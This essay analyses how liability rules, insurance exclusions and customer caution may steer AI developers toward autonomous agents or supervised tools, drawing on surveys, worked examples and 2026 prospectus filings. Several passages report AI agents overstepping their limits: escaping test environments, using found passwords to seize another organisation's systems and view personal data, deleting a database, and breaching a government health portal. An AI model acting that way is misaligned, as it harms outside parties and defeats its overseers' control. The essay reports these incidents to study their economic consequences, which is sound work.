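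In the same example, what developers build depends more on the range of harm that a law covers than on whether the law singles out agents. Suppose that nobody pays for any harm at present and that a fifth of the harm from each product is personal injury. A law that charged developers for all such injuries would cost them 6 for the agent and 1 for the tool, and cut the agent's lead from 20 to 15. If the law applied only to agents, the lead would be 14. Charging developers for all the harm from both products would cost them 30 for the agent and 5 for the tool, and put the tool ahead by 5.

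Agents have so far caused deployers and their customers mostly financial harm, which the strongest of these laws does not cover. New liability for developers would change less where a solvent, well-informed deployer already pays for the harm than where victims now have nobody to sue.

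## Whether liability makes businesses buy fewer agents

A liability cap protects a developer from its customers' claims, but not from lost sales. A business that fears being sued over an agent can cancel it, or never buy it, without proving a defect. If enough businesses did this, developers would have a reason to build something else even if they never paid a claim.

### Managers reminded of the law

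The most direct test of whether liability reduces purchases predates today's agents. *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 1,245 American managers in health care, transport and retail about their plans for AI. All worked at businesses with at least 50 employees.

Each manager first read that early adopters of AI were already profiting from it. A control group then read that businesses would have to think about bias, safety and privacy, while the other managers read about one of four kinds of law instead. Only the text on existing law dealt with liability. Managers given that text read that the law might require a company to avoid careless uses of AI that could harm the public, and that a company could be liable for hiring or firing people based on AI.

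All the managers then chose how many of their business processes would adopt AI in the following year, from none to ten or more. The average was 3.4.

| What the managers read about | Change in planned processes, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Existing law, including liability | −0.62 |
| A proposed federal law on algorithms | −0.55 |
| California's privacy law | −0.44 |
| The rules of their industry's regulator | −0.39 (could be due to chance) |

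The reminder about existing law cut the number of processes in the managers' plans by about 18% of the average. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.1 processes.

The managers' businesses were already subject to these laws, so the reminder didn't change what the businesses stood to lose. Lee and colleagues infer that managers hadn't been thinking much about the laws. If so, liability was reducing demand by less than it could have. But people tend to overestimate a risk that someone has just mentioned, as Geistfeld noted about consumers, so part of the drop may have been an overreaction that would fade before any business cancelled a contract.

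Managers can also state a plan without having to act on it. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* acknowledges that it measured intentions and not behaviour. A short text can just as easily raise intentions to adopt. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), an experiment with German tax advisers, information about automation raised plans to adopt AI by 9.4 percentage points.

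Spending would be a better guide to what developers stand to lose. The reminder about existing law had no detectable effect on the amount managers would budget for AI, but the estimate is very imprecise. Even among managers who gave a budget of at least $10,000, the estimate is consistent with a fall of a third or a rise of a half. The share of the budget for buying AI from outside vendors fell by about two percentage points, from roughly 15%, which could also be chance.

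Information about the law reduced plans to adopt AI mainly at businesses with revenue below $10 million. This is surprising because small companies have the least to lose from a large judgment, so they should respond least to liability. One explanation is that a small company has to pay for legal advice before it can use AI with confidence, and it has fewer sales over which to spread that cost. If so, the expense of understanding the law deterred these managers more than the damages they might have to pay.

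*Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024) is the later journal version of the experiment, but its data are still from August 2019. The survey asked about machine learning, computer vision and language processing. About three-quarters of the managers said their workplace already used machine learning, which is high enough for 2019 to suggest that many defined it loosely. The experiment is decent evidence that thinking about liability makes managers more cautious about AI in general, but it can't show whether they would become more cautious about agents than about tools.

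### Why European businesses do without AI

Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, asks businesses with at least ten employees why they do not use AI. One answer they can choose is that the legal consequences, such as liability for damage, are unclear. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to Bulgaria's chamber of commerce, reports most of the answers for 2025. The figure for cost comes from AI World's *The real obstacle to AI in European businesses is not the technology* (2026), and the figures for large businesses come from Markeviciute's *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (2026).

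| Reason for not using AI, 2025 | Share of non-users that had considered AI | Share of all businesses with 250 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 70.3% | 10.3% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 53.6% | 8.1% |
| Privacy and data protection | 52.7% | 9.3% |
| Cost | 38.4% | 5.5% |
| AI not useful to the business | 17.8% | 1.6% |

Only 11.1% of European businesses had considered AI but were not using it. More than half of these gave unclear legal consequences as a reason, far more than cited cost. They made up about 6% of all European businesses. Some of them would not have used AI even if the law had been clear, because businesses could give several reasons and most lacked the expertise.

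Most of the other non-users had never considered AI. In Germany, almost 90% of establishments that don't use AI see no application for it, according to IAB's *Fast 90 Prozent der Betriebe ohne KI-Nutzung sehen keine Anwendungsmöglichkeiten* (2026). Clearer liability rules would do little to make these businesses adopt AI.

The Eurostat answer also measures the effect of liability only roughly, because it covers whether the law is unclear, not how much a business would have to pay. A business that knew it would have to pay for every mistake might find the legal consequences clear and still refuse to buy, and another might be confused by the AI Act without fearing a lawsuit. The survey leaves out the financial sector, where customers and regulators have more reason than most to pursue a mistake.

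Businesses adopted AI quickly while concern about the law did not fade. The share of European businesses using AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, although part of the increase comes from a wider definition in 2025. Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) reports a rise in Germany from 26% in 2025 to 37% in 2026. Among businesses that had considered AI but did not use it, the share citing concern about the law was 52.5% in 2024 and 53.6% in 2025.

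Legal concerns may matter less than they did, however. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. Industries where more businesses worried about the law, ethics and privacy tended to use less AI, but this link weakened over time, as did the link with cost. The link with missing skills, missing data and incompatible systems grew stronger. Cette and colleagues warn that causation could run in both directions, since a business may discover that it lacks skilled staff only after it starts using AI.

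A customer's reason for canceling an agent matters for research, even though the developer loses the same sale either way. If the agent is too expensive, the developer has a reason to make it cheaper to run, whereas liability gives the developer a reason to make it safer or to offer a tool. The developer may not know why the customer canceled, especially if the customer lets its subscription lapse.

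These surveys provide little information about agents. Eurostat groups many agents and other tools into a single category for AI that automates workflows or assists with decisions. A company that uses an assistant to draft letters but has rejected an agent for paying invoices counts as a user of AI, and nobody asks it why it rejected the agent. The survey would therefore miss businesses choosing assistants over agents, a choice that might redirect developers' research.

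### Exclusions for generative AI

A business whose insurance covers its liability for an agent's mistakes pays a premium and may think no more about them. If the insurer later excludes those mistakes, the business bears the risk again.

Many businesses hold general liability insurance, which covers injuries to other people, damage to their property, and some other wrongs such as defamation. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from these policies using standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy forms for the industry. According to Fenwick, a law firm, the main exclusion applies to all three kinds of harm when they arise out of generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a lawyer who sees more and more insurers applying to state regulators to use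 the wording.

The exclusion depends on what a system produces, not on how independently it acts. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an explanation for insurance agents, describes generative AI as AI that creates content such as text, images and code, in contrast to AI that processes data and makes decisions. If courts follow that distinction, the exclusion applies to both a tool that drafts a safety leaflet and an agent built on a language model. It might not apply to an older system that opens and closes factory valves by itself, although that system is more autonomous than the leaflet tool.

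Lyons (2026, *Arising Out of AI?*) expects disputes over what the exclusions cover. For example, an employee might ask a chatbot for ladder instructions and rewrite half of them before a customer falls. The insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, and the business could blame the employee's changes. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warns that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

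A business that assumes its insurance covers AI agents will buy them as freely as one that has cover, so an exclusion can affect what a business buys only if the business knows about it. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, believes that many businesses have lost cover without realising it. She told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, that most have not bought a separate policy for AI either. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers don't mention AI in their policies, which could lead to disputes over cyber and professional liability claims.

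### When an agent is not a hacker

The losses that agents have caused so far are mostly financial, so general liability insurance would rarely have covered them. Cyber insurance comes closer to covering them because it pays for interrupted business, restoring systems, investigations and legal costs, usually after a specific security event such as a break-in.

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes how insurers responded, based on interviews with eight insurance executives as well as analysts. Most were clarifying how their existing policies apply to AI, and few were adding exclusions. The insurer QBE said it would still pay when AI led to a conventional cyber incident. Beazley, another insurer, said its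 customers wanted broad cyber policies to include AI risks. This is some evidence that businesses worried about AI are seeking insurance rather than giving up on the technology.

An agent can also cause a loss without breaking into anything. Karthik Ramakrishnan, whose company Armilla AI insures AI risks, thinks the hardest cases are those with no conventional attacker and possibly no unauthorised use of a password. Suppose one agent finds a password in a stray file and uses it to delete a database, as happened at PocketOS, while another refunds the wrong customers using access granted by the business using it. The first loss is easier to fit into a cyber policy, so the second business may be the one without cover even though its agent behaved better.

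Insurers are discussing an exclusion for losses that arise when an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision. Some may class such a loss as a non-cyber event. Of the policy terms now being considered, this exclusion comes closest to depending on autonomy. But a cyber policy wouldn't normally cover a clerk's bad decision either, so the exclusion need not favour tools over agents. It would favour them only if the company's other insurance covered the clerk's mistake but not the agent's. According to *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026), conventional policies were not designed with agents in mind.

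Insurers are also considering an exclusion for failures in which one model causes losses at many companies at once. The exclusion would depend on how widely businesses use a model, so it would apply to popular tools as much as to popular agents. It might encourage businesses to avoid the leading developers. Websites that feared fines under the GDPR did the opposite, keeping the largest vendors and dropping smaller ones.

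The 2026 incidents caused no reported damage, and insurers have few past claims from which to estimate what agents will cost them. Without such estimates, they cannot easily charge more to insure an agent than a tool, even if they suspect the agent is riskier.

### What a premium could do

In the earlier example, the form of the insurance determines whether a business prefers the agent or the tool. The agent is worth 100 and causes 30 of expected harm, while the tool is worth 80 and causes 5. If the insurer charges the same premium for either system, the agent stays ahead by 20. If the insurer excludes both, a solvent deployer bears the harm itself, so the agent is worth 70 and the tool 75, and the deployer prefers the tool. An exclusion can therefore shift buyers toward tools even if it never mentions autonomy, because the uninsured risk is larger with an agent.

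The new general liability exclusions are narrower than that. If they removed cover for only a fifth of the harm each system causes, the agent would still lead by 15. Its lead could be larger for a small company that could not pay for all the harm.

Suppose an insurer covers everything and charges 40% more than the claims it expects. The premium is 42 for the agent and 7 for the tool, which leaves them worth 58 and 73. Insurance priced this way would favour tools more strongly than liability alone. But if monitoring that costs 4 reduced the agent's expected harm to 10, its premium would fall to 14. The agent would be worth 82 after both expenses, and the deployer would choose it again.

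At least one company, the San Francisco start-up Harbor, hopes to sell this combination. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), it has raised $10 million to monitor all the agents a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect, and insure the remaining risk. An insurer that watches the agent directly can see how much care the deployer takes, and could set the premium to match. Existing AI policies from Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL cover risks such as poor performance, false output and copyright claims, which are also risks of AI tools.

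Ordinary security requirements may not be enough for agents. Kenneally told Hinton that standard cyber controls had not helped in 92% of AI incidents, though her company has an interest in selling something better. A strong password, for example, does little to stop an agent that already has it. Insurers that want to reduce claims from agents will probably have to ask what each agent is allowed to do.

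### Keeping the agent and limiting it

A business that worries about an agent can restrict it instead of giving it up. The 2019 experiment hints at this. Managers who read about existing law cut their adoption plans, but they also planned to hire more managers and gave more weight to safety. When Lee and colleagues asked who was mainly responsible for ethical problems with AI at their company, 39% of managers named managers like themselves and 21% named the vendor. Managers who hold themselves responsible may well add their own controls before they complain to a vendor.

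Suppose a company pays 10,000 invoices a month, 500 of them for more than $1,000. A clerk who costs $30 an hour takes three minutes to check an invoice. The company could use a tool that recommends payments and have the clerk approve them all, let an agent pay every invoice, or let the agent pay invoices of $1,000 or less and ask the clerk about the rest. The software costs the same in each case.

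| Arrangement | Monthly cost of checking | Expected losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool; the clerk approves every payment | $15,000 | $1,000 | $16,000 |
| Agent; the clerk approves payments above $1,000 | $750 | $3,000 | $3,750 |
| Agent; no approval | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

If somebody else bore the losses, the company would leave the agent unchecked. If the company had to bear them itself, it would limit the agent, which would still be far cheaper than the tool. It would switch to the tool only if the limited agent's expected losses exceeded the tool's by more than $14,250, but here the difference is $2,000.

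For large payments, the limited agent is in practice a tool, because a person decides whether to pay. But it still completes 9,500 payments by itself, so the company needs a model that can read an invoice, find the matching order and operate the payment system. Even a company that approved every payment itself might buy the same model and choose a stricter setting. The developer could then sell just as much even though its customers gave the model far less autonomy.

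If only payments above a fixed amount need approval, an agent could still split a $3,000 invoice into three payments or make thousands of small mistakes in an afternoon. A cap on total daily spending would limit the damage from both. Narrower permissions block some actions entirely. An agent that can read customer records but not delete them cannot wipe the database unless it finds another way in. PocketOS's agent found one in an unrelated file, so permissions have to cover every password the agent might come across.

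Logs help a business find faults early and show an insurer that it supervised the agent, though they don't prevent harm by themselves. They can also help people the agent has harmed. Lee and colleagues point out that AI decisions are easier to audit than human ones, which could lead to more liability claims. A business that keeps logs might therefore face more lawsuits than one that doesn't, but it would be better able to defend itself or show that the developer's model was at fault.

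All of these measures take work, and a developer can win customers by doing some of it for them. It could build in spending limits and readable logs, or train its model to recognise when it should stop and ask. That last skill is of little use in a tool, which always waits for a person. So deployers' caution could create a market for research that makes agents easier to control, without reducing demand for agents. The Brookings article makes the related point that regulation that slows innovation at companies that use AI may encourage it at companies that produce AI, by making neglected fields worth investing in.

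Limits are also easy to relax. After a year without a serious mistake, the company in the example could raise its threshold from $1,000 to $5,000 in a few minutes, and it would then want an agent it could trust with larger payments. A developer that expects this has reason to continue its research on autonomy while its customers are still cautious. It would have less reason to do so in a field where insurers or courts permanently required human approval. If a recruiter always had to make the final decision to reject an applicant, an employer would gain little from software that could make that decision alone, and the developer would gain more by helping the recruiter decide well.

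## What developers have disclosed and what they have changed

Before a company sells shares to the public, it must tell investors what could cost them money. If deployers' losses from agents are likely to reach the developer, its lawyers should foresee this and disclose the risk in the prospectus. Anthropic plans to list on Nasdaq, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus, became public on October 26.

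### Liability for what agents do

Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* that Anthropic tells investors people may sue it for negligence, product liability, failure to warn or breaches of consumer protection law. The harm might come from a model's output, an autonomous agent, or the way a customer uses the technology. These claims are against Anthropic itself, so a victim could bring them even if the deployer passed no liability back to Anthropic.

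Anthropic adds that the law has not settled whether an AI system is a product or a service. In the United States, the seller of a defective product can be liable without being negligent, but a service provider usually can't. Europe's new product liability rules treat software as a product. If American courts did the same, Anthropic's expected cost for each agent would rise even if the agents behaved as before.

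The public filing followed a confidential draft, which Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026), Anthropic warned in a version of the prospectus seen in September that customers as well as users might bring claims over rogue agents. A claim by a customer trying to recover its own loss would be the most direct way for liability to pass from deployer to developer.

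Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, which draws on the same report, reports that Anthropic gave the warning because its agents keep deep access to customers' systems and can run for days, so they might delete data or move money in ways that are hard to reverse. Anthropic also told investors that the liability caps in its contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" against claims over such actions.

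Those caps could greatly reduce what Anthropic owes its customers. If 1,000 customers each lost $5 million because of an agent in half a year, and each had paid Anthropic $120,000 over the previous 12 months, Anthropic would owe at most $120 million under the caps. That is 0.7% of its revenue for the first half of 2026, which was $16.3 billion according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). If courts refused to enforce the caps, Anthropic could owe $5 billion, or 31% of that revenue.

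The draft also raised the question of when an agent's action binds the company that deployed it. Suppose an agent orders 10,000 chairs at $50 each when its deployer wanted 100. If the order is binding, the deployer owes $500,000 and may try to recover most of it from Anthropic. If the order is not binding, the furniture maker is left with the chairs, and no contract limits any claim it brings against Anthropic.

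### Indemnities, insurance and revenue

*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also promised some customers uncapped indemnities. Anthropic's standard business terms include one for intellectual property claims. An uncapped indemnity for agents' mistakes would matter far more here, because a customer with a $5 million loss could recover all of it instead of $120,000.

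Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, equal to about 9% of its half-year revenue, and its insurance did not cover the whole amount. The settlement did not involve agents, but it shows that a developer can pay a very large legal bill and continue the same kind of research.

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity to pay for a much larger disaster. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so it could pay the hypothetical $5 billion 26 times over. Only a catastrophe would therefore make it judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes. The prospect of paying for ordinary accidents should affect it in full wherever the law or a contract makes it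 pay.

The $16.3 billion covers all of Anthropic's products. Knowing how much of it comes from agents would help show how much liability Anthropic would tolerate before leaving the agent market, since DuPont gave up implants partly because they earned it so little. But even Anthropic's accountants might struggle to work out that figure, because a programmer may use the same subscription to direct Claude line by line in the morning and to leave it working alone overnight.

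The filing does provide some evidence about which customers could put pressure on Anthropic. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that a small number of customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft, account for a large part of its revenue. Economic theory predicts that large solvent customers will pass their expected liability back to Anthropic through the price they pay. However, some of Anthropic's revenue comes through distribution channels, so the company paying it may be an intermediary that doesn't deploy agents itself.

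Nolan reports that Anthropic also warns that its dispute with the Pentagon may lead customers to put off buying or demand extra protection in their contracts. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A customer that had lost money because of an agent could demand similar protection.

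### What a list of risks proves

SpaceX's prospectus, which covers the AI developer xAI, devotes 38 of its more than 250 pages to risk, or at most about 15%. Ortutay counts 93 pages on risk in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus, or 28%.

The length of a company's risk section is a poor measure of its liability, however. According to a chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic's section is 69,800 words long and Meta's was 15,600. But the section for Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and probably does not expect many lawsuits over agents, is 50,400 words long.

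Companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, because shareholders can sue over a serious risk that was left out but have little to complain about if a listed risk never materialises. Anthropic's warning about agents therefore shows that its lawyers foresee a possible cost, but not how likely they think that cost is, or that anyone in the laboratory has changed plans because of it.

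A prospectus also covers only harm that could cost shareholders money, so Anthropic has no reason to warn investors about harm that nobody sues over. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes Anthropic for saying little about the risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second prospectus.

Investors could in principle pass the cost of liability on to the laboratory by paying less for its shares. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes says the damage from a failure grows as agents receive more autonomy and access, and can affect investors through legal liability. But outside shareholders will have little say in what Anthropic researches, because a company organised by Anthropic's co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake will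 generally choose most of the directors.

A prospectus can also be a poor guide to what a developer does next. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow its frontier research (work on the most capable models) unless the whole industry did. On November 30, Anthropic announced a delay of its own.

### The changes of 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until January, though its smaller-scale research continues. It also paused releases of new frontier models to the general public. Almazora reports earlier interruptions described in the prospectus.

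OpenAI describes its own pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Axios had earlier reported, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026), that OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, kept training but removed material about cyberattacks from what it used to train its model.

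| Developer | Change | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1; frontier training now has no live internet access | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic (prospectus) | Held off pretraining its next frontier model for more than a month | Protecting its models and other intellectual property from theft |
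| Anthropic (prospectus) | Suspended some cybersecurity evaluations before release and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning | Models had escaped from a test environment |
| Anthropic (Amodei) | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | Improving security and alignment; no incident prompted it |
| Anthropic (Amodei) | Paused general release of new frontier models | Its filters against misuse need to improve |
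| Moonshot | Removed cyberattack material from training | Limiting misuse |

None of the stated causes is deployers' liability or customers' legal exposure. Some have little to do with customers. Anthropic's effort to prevent theft, for instance, protects its own property.

A person who misuses a model is often a criminal whom nobody can find or who has no money to pay, so victims would look to the developer directly. Moonshot has less control than most developers over how its models are used after release, because it publishes their weights, the numbers that determine how they behave. Anybody can then run a copy, so Moonshot has to build in any restriction before release.

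The developers' silence about liability is only weak evidence that liability played no part. A company facing claims over an agent has a reason to avoid saying that it changed its training because customers were losing money, since a plaintiff's lawyer could quote the statement against it. The company would be safer writing that it was "improving alignment", which may describe the same work.

### When the developer runs the agent

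In June 2026 an agent run by OpenAI broke into an Australian government portal holding data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. No OpenAI customer was involved. The government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

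Free Press Journal mentions the breach among the incidents that have led researchers, investors and lawmakers to debate whether the developer or the user should be responsible. In this case OpenAI was both, so any claim would have gone directly to it, with no indemnity, liability cap or contract renewal in between.

Almazora reports similar escapes at Anthropic, where four models got out of their test environments and reached real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic had been testing their cybersecurity skills with an outside partner, and somebody had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet. An early version of one model kept working on an impossible task. It found a stored password, took administrator control of another organisation's system, gathered more passwords, changed settings and viewed one person's personal data.

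Anthropic told everyone affected and found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight. It also stopped part of its work, as the table shows. The model had behaved much like the agent at PocketOS, but the organisation in the test could have sued Anthropic directly, whereas PocketOS was a customer of one of Anthropic's customers.

These incidents show that developers will interrupt research when their own agents harm outsiders. They provide no evidence about whether deployers' liability influences developers' research, because that influence would begin with a deployer's loss. A developer might well react less to such a loss, since its contracts leave most of the loss with the deployer and the developer may never hear about the accident.

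### Work on agents continued

OpenAI kept its agents on the market while it restricted training. Its terms making users responsible for what the agents buy date from September 30, according to ConductAtlas, a day before the training pause ended.

On October 27, the day after it published 93 pages about risks, Anthropic added new connections to other companies' software to Claude for Financial Advisors. It had launched the product two weeks earlier, with the brokerage Charles Schwab among its first partners. One of the new connections, to the cash-management platform Flourish, lets an adviser check interest rates, manage invitations to clients and prepare for meetings without leaving Claude.

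The largest commitments are for computing power. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic can use a data centre to train a tool as easily as an agent, so this spending doesn't commit it to agents. But the company needs enormous sales to cover the spending, which makes it costly to give up whichever product customers will pay most for.

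Anthropic's business plan commits it to autonomy more directly. Mowshowitz reads the core of the plan as using AI to improve AI, and thinks Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. In a filing that Nolan quotes, the company tells investors that its models already "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research.

This internal work weakens the link between deployers' liability and research direction. In the earlier example, liability cut a developer's earnings from agents to 0.0625, too little to justify agent research that cost 0.1. If using the same research in its own laboratory is worth another 0.05 to the developer, the total is 0.1125 and the research goes ahead. Customers' liability does not reduce the 0.05, because the internal use involves no customer.

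Amodei announced one restraint on Anthropic's internal use of its models. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The delay does not reduce the model's autonomy.

### Controls that customers' risk could explain

Claude for Financial Advisors is the best candidate for a product designed around its customers' legal exposure. Anthropic emphasises that a person must still review and approve investment recommendations, client messages, compliance decisions and other regulated activities. It recommends that registered advisers buy its Enterprise plan, which includes audit logs that help them keep records. Another feature checks the wording of client messages against the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Marketing Rule, which governs how advisers advertise.

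Here the deployer's legal duties have clearly shaped what the developer sells. These duties come more from a regulator than from the courts, but an adviser would pay for a breach either way. Anthropic could lose sales as a result, since an adviser that can't show the SEC its records has a reason to buy another product.

Claude is a tool when it drafts an investment recommendation and an adviser decides whether to send it. However, it is taking on more of the work around that decision, and each new connection gives it access to another system. Nothing about the required approval suggests that Anthropic needed different research to provide it. Claude models also power coding agents, including the one at PocketOS, and Anthropic could relax the approval requirement later without training a new model.

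According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's filing includes a more general policy that it may delay, restrict or withhold a model if evaluations or monitoring show that the model needs more testing. Anthropic tells investors that doing so could damage its relationships with customers. Customers worried about liability ought to welcome more testing, so Anthropic seems to expect many of its customers to prefer getting the model sooner.

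OpenAI's new controls apply before any customer is involved. Its strongest models continually test the containment around its training systems, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A developer that planned to keep training highly autonomous agents would have even more reason to want this kind of sandbox (an enclosed environment in which software can do little damage), because better containment makes that research safer to continue.

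Moonshot weakened its model's hacking skills by removing cyberattack material, which lowered its score on a test of them from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one kept about five-sixths of the improvement. The removed material concerned one dangerous skill, which a person using the model as a tool could misuse as easily as an agent could.

Anthropic's pause in higher-risk reinforcement learning comes closest to a change in research direction. Agents learn to act by practising in reinforcement learning environments, so a developer that permanently gave up the riskiest ones might end up with models better suited to advising than acting. But Anthropic has described this as a pause, and if it reopens the same environments with the internet properly disconnected, it will have changed its safeguards but not its research direction.

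### Separating liability from other causes

Developers also had several other reasons to be cautious. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must by law weigh its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects, so it might accept a costly delay even without the threat of liability. It also tells investors that an accident at any frontier developer could provoke a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt the whole industry. A rival's accident could therefore make Anthropic more careful even though nobody could sue Anthropic over it.

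Regulators were also pressing developers directly. In October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded material from Anthropic on consumer protection, privacy and product safety. In September its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had rejected the idea that agents "break loose" by themselves and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. He also asked whether an innocent user should be responsible for a result that nobody foresaw. A developer that tightened its controls that autumn might have been responding to the FTC, its customers or both.

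Insurance allows a cleaner comparison, because some American insurers have adopted the new exclusions for generative AI and others have not. An exclusion makes an accident more expensive for the deployer but doesn't change the model, the news or the rules for developers. Researchers could compare similar clinics with and without the exclusion. If the clinics with it cancelled more agents, or replaced more of them with tools, liability would be the most likely reason, provided that those clinics knew they had lost cover.

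That would test whether liability changes what deployers buy. To test whether it changes research, one could compare developers whose customers face different liability, much as Aghion and colleagues compared car makers that faced different fuel prices. Suppose one developer makes 60% of its sales to businesses whose liability has risen, and another makes 20%. Over the next two years, the share of research computing used to train models to work without human approval falls from 50% to 44% at the first developer and from 50% to 48% at the second. Public alarm about AI would affect both, so only the additional four-point fall at the first developer would be attributed to deployers' liability.

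With so few frontier developers, one chief executive's change of mind could produce the same gap. Comparing how a single developer treats different customers would help. If it adds approval steps and logs mainly for customers in fields where lawsuits are common, such as health care and lending, then customers' liability explains this better than a general concern for safety, which would lead it to protect everyone. Anthropic's advice to investment advisers fits this pattern, although a developer might also reserve logs for its most expensive plan simply because large companies will pay for them.

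Reputation is harder to rule out as an explanation, because accidents that cost deployers money often make the news too. Arbitration could help separate the effects of reputation and liability, since it lets a deployer pursue a claim against a developer privately. A developer worried only about its reputation would have little reason to respond to a secret settlement, while one worried about liability would respond to the payment, and would respond less to a notorious accident for which it owed nothing. Developers have records of these settlements and of how much computing power they use to train agents. Securities law requires listed companies to report what they spend on research, but not how much of it goes to agents.
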